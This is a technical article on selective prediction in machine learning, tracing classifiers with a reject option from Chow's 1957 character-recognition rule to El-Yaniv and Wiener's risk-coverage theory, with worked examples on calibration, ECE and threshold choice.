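# Selective prediction: using confidence to abstain, and measuring how well confidence ranks errors

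## Classifiers that may decline to answer

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model withhold its answer when its confidence is low. The model then makes fewer errors among the answers it gives, but leaves some inputs unanswered. Researchers also call it abstention, classification with a reject option, or selective classification, the term El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They trace the subject back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 and consider it useful in medical diagnosis and bioinformatics, where very low error matters and a partial service is acceptable. Declining to answer makes sense when there is a fallback. In an example from Ruggieri and Pugnana's (2025) survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a doctor with contradictory test results withholds the diagnosis and may order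 more tests.

### A classifier, a score and a threshold

An ordinary classifier f takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. The usual choice is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], over the distribution that inputs and labels come from. With the 0/1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Nobody knows the true distribution, so people estimate the risk by the average loss on m labelled examples.

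A confidence function κ (kappa) gives each prediction a score, higher for predictions more likely to be right. For neural networks the most common κ is the softmax response. A classification network ends in one raw number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax response is the largest of a network's softmax outputs. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) named this score in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, though they say it had been neural-network folklore for years. Other confidence functions are possible, and κ can even be a separate model that doesn't affect the predictions of the classifier f, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023)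 point out in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*.

A threshold θ then turns the score into a selection function g:

g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise

The selective classifier is the pair (f, g). It returns f(x) where g(x) = 1 and "don't know" where g(x) = 0. (Galil and colleagues write > in place of ≥, which matters only for a score that falls exactly on the threshold.)

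Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

coverage φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

selective risk R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Replacing the expectations with averages over m labelled examples gives a coverage of (1/m) Σᵢ g(xᵢ) and a selective risk of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ), which is the average loss on the accepted examples. Selective risk equals the ordinary risk of f when g accepts every example, and is undefined when g accepts none because the denominator is zero.

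### Ten predictions

To see the trade-off between the two quantities, suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, and κ ranks them in the order below. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold to that row's score, so that the model answers on that row and all rows above it.

| Rank | Score κ | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
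| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.77 | right | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.75 | right | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.73 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.71 | right | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.69 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The last two columns give the risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. Risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.3, rises to 0.25 with the first wrong prediction, and falls to 0.14 after three more right ones. The second error raises it to 0.25 again, and after a small dip it ends at 0.30. κ affects the rest of the curve by ordering the predictions, but the end point depends only on f, which gets three of the ten wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe an ideal κ as one that never gives a prediction with a higher loss more confidence than one with a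 lower loss, though they add that one cannot expect to have such a function. Here, it would rank all seven right predictions first and keep the risk at zero up to a coverage of 0.7.

With thousands of test examples, the curve's teeth shrink and it usually looks smooth. Galil and colleagues plot one for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The network is about 95% accurate when it answers on every picture. When it declines to answer on the fifth of the pictures where it is least confident, selective risk falls to about 0.5%. The curves of two classifiers can cross, in which case neither classifier is better at every coverage. This is one reason researchers have looked for single-number summaries such as AURC, the area under the curve.

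The sample figures are estimates, and at low coverage they are based on very few cases. The error rate of zero at a coverage of 0.3 comes from three predictions. A model with a true error rate of 30% on the inputs it accepts would get all three right about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

### Three ways to state what is wanted

The curve is a menu, and somebody has to choose from it. Ruggieri and Pugnana set out three forms that the choice can take.

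The user can set a penalty a for each abstention, relative to a penalty of 1 for each error. The task is then to minimise the expected penalty E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x) + a(1 − g(x))]. For the ten predictions, with a = 0.2, the best choice is to answer the first three and decline the other seven, for a total penalty of 1.4. With a = 0.3, it is better to answer seven, for a total of 1.9 (one error and three abstentions), and with a = 0.6, to answer nine.

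It is often hard to say how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of comparing an autopilot that disengages with one that makes a mistake. They prefer to set a limit on risk and find the selective classifier with the largest coverage among those with R(f, g) ≤ ε. El-Yaniv and Wiener similarly describe a user who asks for at most 2% error and as much coverage as that permits. For the ten predictions, a limit of 0.15 leads to seven answers, and a limit of 0.10 leads to three.

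The user can instead set a floor on coverage, φ(f, g) ≥ c, and look for the lowest selective risk that satisfies it. This suits a service whose human reviewers can take over only a fixed number of cases. In the example, a floor of 0.5 again leads to seven answers, because the risk is lower at a coverage of 0.7 than at 0.5. On larger samples, the usual method is simpler. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe it as setting the threshold at the (1 − c)·100th percentile of the scores on held-out data, which is the 30th percentile for a coverage of 0.7. The data should be held out because a threshold chosen on the training set may overfit to it.

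The three requests all led to seven answers partly by chance, because the numbers are small, and partly because the problems are related. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that all three have the same form of optimal solution. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss for each input, and the selection function accepts the inputs where that expected loss is below a cut-off. The problems differ in how the user arrives at the cut-off.

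The solution also needs to choose at random whether to answer inputs that score exactly at the cut-off. Suppose 60% of inputs share one score, the other 40% share a lower one, and the user wants a coverage of exactly 0.8. No threshold achieves this on its own, but the model can accept every input in the upper group and accept each input in the lower group with probability one half. El-Yaniv and Wiener's original definition already allows this, because their g takes any value between 0 and 1 and the model answers with that probability.

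### Ranking and calibration

A threshold is only compared with the scores, so if we double both the threshold and every score in the table, the same predictions pass. In general, if h is a strictly increasing function, then κ(x) ≥ θ holds exactly when h(κ(x)) ≥ h(θ), so κ and h(κ) have the same risk-coverage curve. For this reason, Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that κ rank inputs coherently, and they leave open whether softmax responses should be called probabilities. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes the same point for language models. Once a threshold on κ decides what to withhold, performance depends on how well κ ranks inputs by likely correctness. It also depends on the accuracy of f, but κ cannot change that. A common measure of the ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a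 randomly chosen incorrect one.

Calibration is a different property, which depends on the actual values of the scores. A score is calibrated if, among predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made the subject prominent in deep learning, gives the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibrated scores must lie between 0 and 1, so the doubled scores, which run up to 1.96, cannot be calibrated, although they work as well as before for deciding when to abstain.

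The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. A finite sample rarely has many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so ECE groups them into bins of equal width, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Galil and colleagues use 15 bins, but five bins of width 0.2 are enough for ten predictions. The first five scores fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.80. The other five fall in the next bin, with a mean confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.14 and 0.13, so ECE is 0.135. Squaring the scores lowers the mean confidences to 0.88 and 0.53 and ECE to about 0.075, which is a considerable improvement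 in calibration, but it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve.

In the reverse case, all ten predictions have a confidence of 0.7. ECE is exactly zero because seven of the ten are right, but a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) use such a flat score in *Beyond ECE* to show that ECE can be perfect even when the confidence signal is useless. They also object to ECE as a measure of calibration because it counts a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, that gap means an error rate of 50% instead of the expected 45%, but at 0.95 it means 10% instead of 5%, twice as many errors as expected.

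Galil and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. A has an ECE of zero and B, by the formula above, has an ECE of 0.40. Yet an investor can avoid every mistake by ignoring B's low-confidence predictions, while A's constant confidence gives no way to identify its 5% of errors. Which model is better depends on the cost of abstaining. If each error costs 1 and each abstention costs a, B costs an average of 0.6a per stock and A costs 0.05 when it always answers, so B is better only when a is below about 0.08.

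Some methods that repair calibration also change the ranking of predictions. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy of that bin. The ten predictions would have only two scores, 0.8 for the first five and 0.6 for the rest. ECE falls to zero, but a threshold can no longer select exactly three or seven answers, the best cut-offs in the table. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, first list histogram binning among the methods that leave the accepted set unchanged, but later warn against it for selective use because of these ties. The warning is safer to follow, because the first claim fails whenever the threshold has to split a tied group.

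Temperature scaling divides all logits by one fitted constant before the softmax. It keeps the order of the classes within each input, but as Rabanser and Papernot note, it can change the order of confidence between inputs. For example, an input with logits 2, 0 and −20 has a softmax response of 0.88, and one with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a softmax response of 0.91. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses their order. A higher temperature shifts probability from the top class to the others, and the second input has two other classes to receive it, while the first has in effect one. This reversal cannot happen with only two classes.

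Confidence scores from language models are often poorly calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines two such scores, the confidence a model reports in words and the agreement among several sampled answers. The paper evaluates both with AUROC rather than ECE because either score may rise with correctness and still be a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

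Calibration matters to users who calculate the threshold from the loss assigned to abstaining, while those who choose it using held-out data need only the order of the scores. If an abstention has a loss of 0.3, the classifier should answer when its chance of being right is at least 0.7. Applied to the raw scores in the table, that rule accepts nine predictions for a total loss of 2.3, compared with 1.9 at the best threshold, because the scores are too high. Applied to the binned scores, which have an ECE of zero, it accepts five predictions for a loss of 2.5. This is the lowest loss possible with only two distinct scores, since answering all or none would give 3.0, but it is still higher than the loss from the overconfident raw scores, which order the predictions more finely.

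## 1957 to 2008: Chow's rule and thresholds on estimated probabilities

The rule that calculates a threshold from the cost of abstaining came from work on building machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published it in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). That paper already has the costs, the option to reject and the threshold. Its 1970 sequel added an exact relation between errors and rejections. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Some later authors nevertheless begin the history with the sequel. Pugnana (2024), in *Topics in Selective Prediction*, dates the reject option to it, and Franc and colleagues credit it with the cost model.

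### The price of a wrong character

Chow's machine reads digits and symbols printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. A read head turns each character into an electrical signal, and sampling the signal gives a list of voltages x. With perfect printing and no electrical noise, x would match one of the known signals exactly. In practice it rarely does, so the machine must either name a character or reject the input, which then goes to a rescan or a clerk. One simple design that Chow describes rejects whenever the second-best match comes within a fixed fraction of the best. He looked for the best possible design, assuming that the engineer knows how often each character i occurs, pᵢ, and how likely the voltages x are when the character is i, F(x | i). Bayes' formula then gives the probability of each character after the machine has seen x:

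P(i | x) = pᵢ F(x | i) / Σⱼ pⱼ F(x | j)

Suppose a right answer costs C_c, a rejection C_r and an error C_e, in increasing order. If the machine answers with character k, it is right with probability P(k | x), so its expected cost is

C_c · P(k | x) + C_e · (1 − P(k | x))

An error costs more than a right answer, so the cheapest answer is the most probable character. A rejection costs C_r whatever the character is. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when

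maxₖ P(k | x) ≥ (C_e − C_r) / (C_e − C_c)

Suppose a misread cheque costs a bank 10 dollars, a rejected one costs 1 dollar of a clerk's time, and a correct reading costs nothing. The threshold on the probability of a correct reading is then 9/10. At a probability of 0.95, answering has an expected cost of 50 cents, less than the 1 dollar for rejecting, so the machine should answer. At 0.85, the expected cost of answering is 1.50 dollars, so the machine should reject.

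This single threshold depends on all errors having the same loss. Chow's general version assigns a separate loss to each confusion, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine calculates the expected loss of rejecting and of each possible answer, then takes the option with the lowest, which may not be the most probable character. Suppose a signal is a four with probability 0.6 and an asterisk with probability 0.4. Reading a four as an asterisk has a loss of 2, reading an asterisk as a four has a loss of 10, and rejecting has a loss of 1.5. The expected loss is 4 for answering "four" and 1.2 for answering "asterisk", so the machine should print an asterisk.

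Chow also considered a user who fixes the share of inputs to reject instead of setting penalties for errors and rejections. The single-threshold rule makes the fewest errors possible at that share, because any other rule would answer some inputs below the threshold and reject equally many above it. Swapping those decisions could only add right answers.

If the noise is bounded, some voltages can arise from only one character, and a machine that answers only on those voltages makes no errors. Its rejection rate depends on how distinct the printed characters are. Chow suggested grading typefaces and printing by the share of signals that are unambiguous in this way.

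### What one more rejection buys

The sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), restates the rule in terms of the conditional error, the probability that the best guess is wrong for a given input:

q(x) = 1 − maxₖ P(k | x)

If we set the loss to 0 for a right answer and 1 for an error, the loss t for a rejection is between 0 and 1, and the machine rejects when q(x) > t. The best guess among n classes has a probability of at least 1/n, so q(x) is at most 1 − 1/n. With two classes, the machine therefore never rejects if t is one half or more.

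Chow describes the machine by two rates. The rejection rate R(t) is the share of inputs it rejects, which is one minus the coverage. The error rate E(t) is the share of all inputs it answers wrongly, so the selective risk is E(t) / (1 − R(t)).

To relate the two, lower the threshold from t to t − Δ. The machine now also rejects the inputs whose conditional error lies between t − Δ and t. If they make up a share ΔR of all inputs, the machine would have answered between (t − Δ)·ΔR and t·ΔR of them wrongly, and E falls by that amount. Repeating the step all the way down to zero, where no errors remain, and making Δ ever smaller gives

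E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ τ dR(τ)

The minus sign is there because R falls as the threshold τ rises. Where the curve of E against R is smooth, its slope is −t. At t = 0.1, ten further rejections remove one error and nine right answers. The exchange gets worse as the machine rejects more, because it rejects the most doubtful inputs first. Integrating by parts gives the expected cost as an area:

E(t) + t·R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(τ) dτ

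One of Chow's examples can be checked by hand. It has two equally common classes, the first spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the second over the interval from 0.5 to 2.5. They overlap between 0.5 and 1, where 3/8 of all inputs fall. The first class is twice as probable as the second in the overlap, so the conditional error is 1/3 there and zero everywhere else. The machine rejects the whole overlap and makes no errors if t is below 1/3. If t is above 1/3, it answers everything and gets 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8 of the inputs wrong. The integral also gives 1/8, because R drops by 3/8 in a single jump at τ = 1/3.

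### Two overlapping bell curves

Chow's other example has two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance. Take means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1. The ratio of the two densities at x is exp(2x), so the conditional error is

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2|x|))

For t = 0.1, the machine rejects when exp(2|x|) < 9, or |x| < ln(9)/2 = 1.10. An input from the class at +1 falls in this band with probability Φ(0.10) − Φ(−2.10) = 0.521, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It falls below the band and is misclassified with probability Φ(−2.10) = 0.018. By symmetry, the rejection and error probabilities are the same for the other class. The table gives these probabilities for other rejection costs.

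| Rejection cost t | Rejects when \|x\| is below | Rejection rate R | Errors as share of all inputs, E | Selective risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.205 | 0.077 | 0.097 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.334 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.521 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | 1.47 | 0.675 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.902 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

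At t = 0.1, selective risk falls from 15.9% to 3.7% and the expected cost from 0.159 to 0.070, but the machine answers fewer than half of its inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it avoids about 141 errors and withholds about 380 correct answers. The first 20% of rejections remove 8 percentage points of error. Going from t = 0.05 to t = 0.01 rejects a further 23% of the inputs but removes only 0.6 percentage points of error.

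This problem is hard because the classes overlap a lot. If the means are four standard deviations apart instead of two, the machine rejects only 6.8% of inputs at the same rejection cost of 0.1, and doing so lowers selective risk from 2.3% to 0.6%. No rejection rule could do better in either case, because this one uses the true probabilities.

### An error rate without labels

The integral for E(t) depends only on the rejection rate at each threshold. A reading machine can count its own rejections, but someone has to compare its answers with the documents to find the errors. Chow therefore proposed calculating the error rate from the rejection curve on unlabelled data. With no rejections, the calculated error rate is the average of q(x) over the inputs. He also suggested comparing the theoretical curve with the observed one to check whether the assumed distributions are right.

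Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell developed both ideas in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972), which is also in Agrawala's collection. They showed that unlabelled data can give a more precise estimate than labelled data, because a label only records each input as a 0 or a 1, while q(x) gives its exact chance of being an error. With n classes, using q(x) lowers the variance per input by at least E/n. For the two Gaussians, the variance is at most 0.054 instead of 0.134, so if the true probabilities are known, 1,000 unlabelled inputs give as precise an estimate as at least 2,400 labelled ones.

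For this estimate, the scores only need to be calibrated on the data in question; they don't have to be the true probabilities. Overconfident scores make the estimate too low. The ten predictions in the previous section have an average score of 0.835, which implies an error rate of 16.5%, but three of the ten are wrong.

Fukunaga and Kessell found the same fault when the probabilities came from a fitted model. They drew inputs with eight features from two Gaussian classes and estimated the means and covariances from 2 to 50 training examples per feature in each class. Although the assumed form of the distributions was correct, the error estimate from the rejection curve "drastically underestimates the errors actually incurred". The rejection rule itself was less affected. In a related calculation for classes with equal covariances, its average performance was reasonably close to the optimum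 with ten or more training examples per feature in each class.

Noise in the estimates doesn't cancel out, because the classifier takes the largest estimated probability, and the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too large. In an extreme case, *Nonparametric Bayes Error Estimation Using Unclassified Samples* (1973), also by Fukunaga and Kessell, estimates the conditional error at x as zero if the two nearest training examples belong to the same class and one half if they don't. Suppose the true class probabilities around x are 0.7 and 0.3, so that the conditional error is 0.3. With plenty of training data, the two neighbours disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the average estimate is 0.21. Because the estimate is too low on average, Fukunaga and Kessell used it as a lower bound on the error of the best classifier.

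### Thresholds on estimated probabilities

Chow admitted in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. An alternative is to estimate the probabilities from data and put them into his formula. Ruggieri and Pugnana credit Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) with extending the theory to this "plug-in" approach. Small mistakes in the estimates do limited harm. If an estimate leads to the wrong choice between answering and rejecting, t lies between the true conditional error and the estimate, so the excess loss cannot be larger than the estimation error. For example, with t = 0.1, a true error of 0.14 and an estimate of 0.08, the machine answers with an expected loss of 0.14 when it could have rejected with a loss of 0.10. The excess is 0.04, while the estimate was off by 0.06. When the true error is far from t, a mistaken estimate often doesn't change the decision.

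Larger errors in the estimated probabilities can put the threshold in the wrong place or rank the inputs in the wrong order. A misplaced threshold is easier to correct. *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Cordella et al., 1995) addresses this problem for neural networks with one or more layers between their inputs and outputs. These networks typically have one output per class, and the outputs need not behave like probabilities. The paper's reject option required no prior knowledge of the class distributions.

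*Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, an undated set of lecture slides, describes a method of this type. An answer may be unreliable because the input is unlike anything in the training set or because it lies in a region where classes overlap. The method computes a reliability score for each of these reasons and combines the two scores, for example by taking their average or minimum. For a perceptron, the first score could be the largest output and the second could be the gap between the two largest outputs. Outputs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would then suggest an unfamiliar input, while outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would suggest confusion between two classes.

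The threshold comes from labelled examples and the costs. Rejecting a wrong answer saves C_e − C_r, and rejecting a right one loses C_r − C_c. The slides call the ratio of these two differences the normalised cost:

C_n = (C_e − C_r) / (C_r − C_c)

With the bank's costs of 10, 1 and 0, the ratio is 9. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the total cost as long as it rejects more than one error for every nine correct answers it rejects. This is Chow's condition q(x) > 0.1 again, except that the user counts errors instead of trusting the network's outputs. Counting them requires a set of labelled examples, which Chow had hoped to do without.

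### One threshold for each class

No choice of threshold helps when the scores rank the inputs wrongly. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) study a case where the probability estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. They illustrate it with a graph of two overlapping Gaussians, and we can use the pair centered at +1 and −1 as a numerical example.

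Suppose the classifier estimates the log-odds, ln(P(+1 | x) / P(−1 | x)), as 2x + 1 when the true value is 2x, so it favours the class at +1. With a threshold of 0.9 on the estimated probability, the machine rejects when x is between −1.60 and 0.60, while the best rejection band runs from −1.10 to 1.10. As a result, it answers "+1" too often and "−1" too rarely. Changing the threshold changes the band's width but leaves it centred on −0.5, so no threshold gives the best band. If the user adjusts the threshold until the machine rejects 52% of inputs, the rate in the table above, selective risk is 5.7%, compared with 3.7% for the best band.

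Using a separate threshold for each answer solves the problem. The machine should accept "+1" when its estimated probability is at least 0.96 and "−1" when its estimated probability is at least 0.77. The biased classifier gives these values at x = 1.10 and x = −1.10, so the machine again abstains on the best band, between those two points. Separate thresholds change the ranking of the inputs, which recalibrating all the scores with one increasing function cannot do.

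Fumera and colleagues state that, for any rejection rate, there are class thresholds that make the accepted answers at least as accurate as a single threshold on the same estimates does. They leave the proof to an internal report, but the best class thresholds cannot do worse than a single threshold, because setting them all to the same value is equivalent to using one. How much they improve accuracy depends on the errors in the estimates. If a classifier ranks inputs badly within one predicted class, a threshold for that class cannot correct the ranking.

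A search algorithm finds the thresholds, starting with values so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change with the largest gain in accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when it can't improve accuracy further within the permitted rejection rate. It isn't guaranteed to find the best thresholds.

Fumera and colleagues tested the method on overhead optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a multilayer perceptron to assign each pixel to one of five classes, such as sugar beet, carrots or bare soil, from 15 brightness values. They used 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate they compared,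 up to 20%, and they drew similar conclusions for the perceptron. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels on which they measured accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a sample more closely than one can, so some of the gain might disappear on new images.

### Learning where to reject

With two classes and a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule depends only on whether P(+1 | x) is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between. In *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss* (2008), Peter Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp train a classifier to make that three-way decision without first estimating the probability.

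They start from the support vector machine, a standard method for two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It learns a function f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. To allow rejection, the classifier can answer only when f(x) is far enough from zero. Minimising the total loss on the training data directly is very hard, because the loss on each example falls in steps as y·f(x) rises, from 1 (wrong) to t (rejected) to 0 (right). The support vector machine avoids a similar difficulty by minimising the hinge loss, which is 1 − y·f(x) where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. The hinge loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. An algorithm that moves downhill on a convex loss cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

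Bartlett and Wegkamp make the hinge steeper on the wrong side. With z = y·f(x), their loss is

- 1 − bz for z < 0, where b = (1 − t)/t
- 1 − z for z between 0 and 1
- 0 for z above 1

For t = 0.1 the slope b is 9. To see why this works, take an input for which the class +1 has probability p, and let f(x) = u be between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 + 9u) = 1 + (9 − 10p)u

The expected loss falls as u grows if p is greater than 0.9, and rises if p is less than 0.9. The same calculation for negative u gives a turning point at p = 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest at f(x) = +1 when p is above 0.9, at f(x) = −1 when p is below 0.1, and at f(x) = 0 in between, which is exactly where Chow's rule rejects. With the ordinary hinge loss, b is 1 and both turning points are at p = 0.5, so the ideal f jumps from −1 to +1, leaving no region for rejection.

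A function learned from limited data won't reach the ideal, but the loss also limits how far it can fall short. If the classifier rejects when f(x) is between −0.5 and 0.5, its expected cost exceeds that of Chow's rule by no more than its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A low convex loss therefore guarantees a low cost, provided that the class of functions contains one close to the ideal.

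The method fixes the rejection cost before training. If the price of a clerk's time doubles, t and b change, and the user has to retrain the classifier. A user with good probability estimates would only have to move a threshold. The ideal f also has the same value, +1, for inputs with p = 0.91 and p = 0.999. Predicting +1 is the right decision for both when the rejection cost is 0.1, but a user who later wants fewer errors cannot use f to decide which of the two to reject first.

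## 2010: Trading coverage for risk, and learning without error

El-Yaniv and Wiener took the price of an abstention out of the problem in 2010. Apart from the difficulty of setting that price, they had a theoretical reason: a theorem about the total cost applies only to one way of counting costs. If a theorem bounds coverage and selective risk separately, a user can put the two bounds into any cost formula, or work with a limit on risk or a floor on coverage instead. (They credit the last two options to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek.)

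They therefore study pairs of a risk r and a coverage c. A pair is achievable if some learning algorithm, given m random training examples, produces with probability at least 1 − δ a selective classifier with risk at most r and coverage at least c. The small number δ allows for an unlucky training set. The best achievable pairs form a curve, which they call the risk-coverage trade-off. Chow had worked out this curve for a known distribution, but here the learner has only a sample. According to El-Yaniv and Wiener, earlier studies had shown that particular methods achieve particular points, but nobody had tried to prove that any point was not achievable.

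Ordinary learning is at one end of the curve, with full coverage and the lowest risk possible at that coverage. What they call perfect learning is at the other end, where the risk is zero with certainty. A classifier that always abstains achieves this trivially, so the question is how much coverage is possible without errors.

Their answer assumes that the labels are noise-free. The learner chooses from a known class F of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses, and one of them, f*, labels every input correctly. The learner doesn't know f* or the distribution of the inputs.

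### Answering only where all candidates agree

The strategy for perfect learning has three steps:

1. Keep every hypothesis in F that labels all the training examples correctly. This set is the version space.
2. For a new input x, compare the labels that the hypotheses in the version space give it.
3. If they all give the same label, answer with it. Otherwise abstain.

Because f* fits every training example, it is always in the version space. When every hypothesis in the version space gives x the same label, that label matches f*'s, so it is correct. This holds for any distribution of inputs and any training set, and a small or unlucky sample only lowers coverage.

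No other strategy that is certain to avoid errors can have higher coverage. Suppose another strategy predicts "+1" on an input x₀ where the version space is divided. Some hypothesis in the version space labels x₀ as −1, and the training data do not rule it out as the true f*. If it is f*, and x₀ has nonzero probability, the strategy's risk is above zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that this optimal rule does not come from a threshold on a confidence score, which was the usual way to decide when to abstain.

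For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis outputs +1 at or above some cut point and −1 below it. The training examples are 0.20 and 0.35, labeled −1, and 0.60 and 0.90, labeled +1. Any cut point between 0.35 and 0.60 fits them. The strategy outputs −1 up to 0.35 and +1 from 0.60, and abstains on the 25% of inputs in between. An ordinary learner might put its cut point in the middle of the gap, at 0.475. If the true cut point is 0.40, that learner gets 7.5% of inputs wrong.

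With m random training points, the strategy abstains on the gap around the true cut point s. The nearest training point above s is more than a distance u away if all m points miss an interval of length u, which has probability (1 − u)ᵐ. Integrating this from u = 0 to 1 − s gives the average distance, and the same calculation works below s. The average abstention rate is the sum of the two distances:

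(2 − sᵐ⁺¹ − (1 − s)ᵐ⁺¹) / (m + 1)

This is very close to 2/(m + 1) unless s is near 0 or 1, so with 99 training points the strategy abstains on about 2% of inputs. The average gap between neighbouring points is half that, 1/(m + 1), but the cut point is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

### Testing agreement with two fits

A version space can contain infinitely many hypotheses, so a program cannot compare them one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener wait until a new input x arrives and then try to fit the training data twice, once with x added as a +1 example and once with x added as a −1 example. If both fits succeed without an error, two hypotheses in the version space disagree on x, and the classifier abstains. If only one succeeds, its label is the answer. (Their lemma has "either" where its proof needs "both".)

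In the example above, a cut point of 0.45 labels an input at 0.50 as +1, and a cut point of 0.55 labels it as −1. Both fit the training data, so the classifier abstains. It labels an input at 0.70 as +1, because any cut point above 0.70 would misclassify the training example at 0.60.

Linear classifiers separate the classes with a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions, so each fit is a test of whether such a boundary exists. Fast algorithms for this test already existed. The test can also improve another rejection rule, because there is no reason to reject an input on which the version space agrees. The most common rule for linear classifiers rejects inputs close to the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that accepting those on which the version space agrees improved this rule's risk-coverage curve, but they print no figures.

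### Coverage with a finite class

If F contains a finite number |F| of hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ the strategy's coverage is at least

1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

(If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces |F|.) The proof starts with any group of hypotheses that all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of inputs. The whole group can remain in the version space only if all m training points fall where the group agrees, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm). F has 2^|F| groups, so the probability that any such group remains is at most 2^|F| · exp(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

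With 1,024 hypotheses, 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 92.9%. A standard bound for ordinary learning limits the error rate of any hypothesis that fits the same examples to at most (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/m, or 0.1%. The user may therefore have to give up as much as 7.1% of the answers to remove an error rate of at most 0.1%. If both bounds were exact, this would be worthwhile only if an error were more than about 70 times as bad as an abstention.

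The difference grows with the size of the hypothesis class, because the bound for perfect learning contains |F| and the bound for ordinary learning contains only its logarithm. With a million hypotheses, the ordinary error bound rises to 0.17%, while perfect learning needs about 700,000 examples before the theorem guarantees any coverage.

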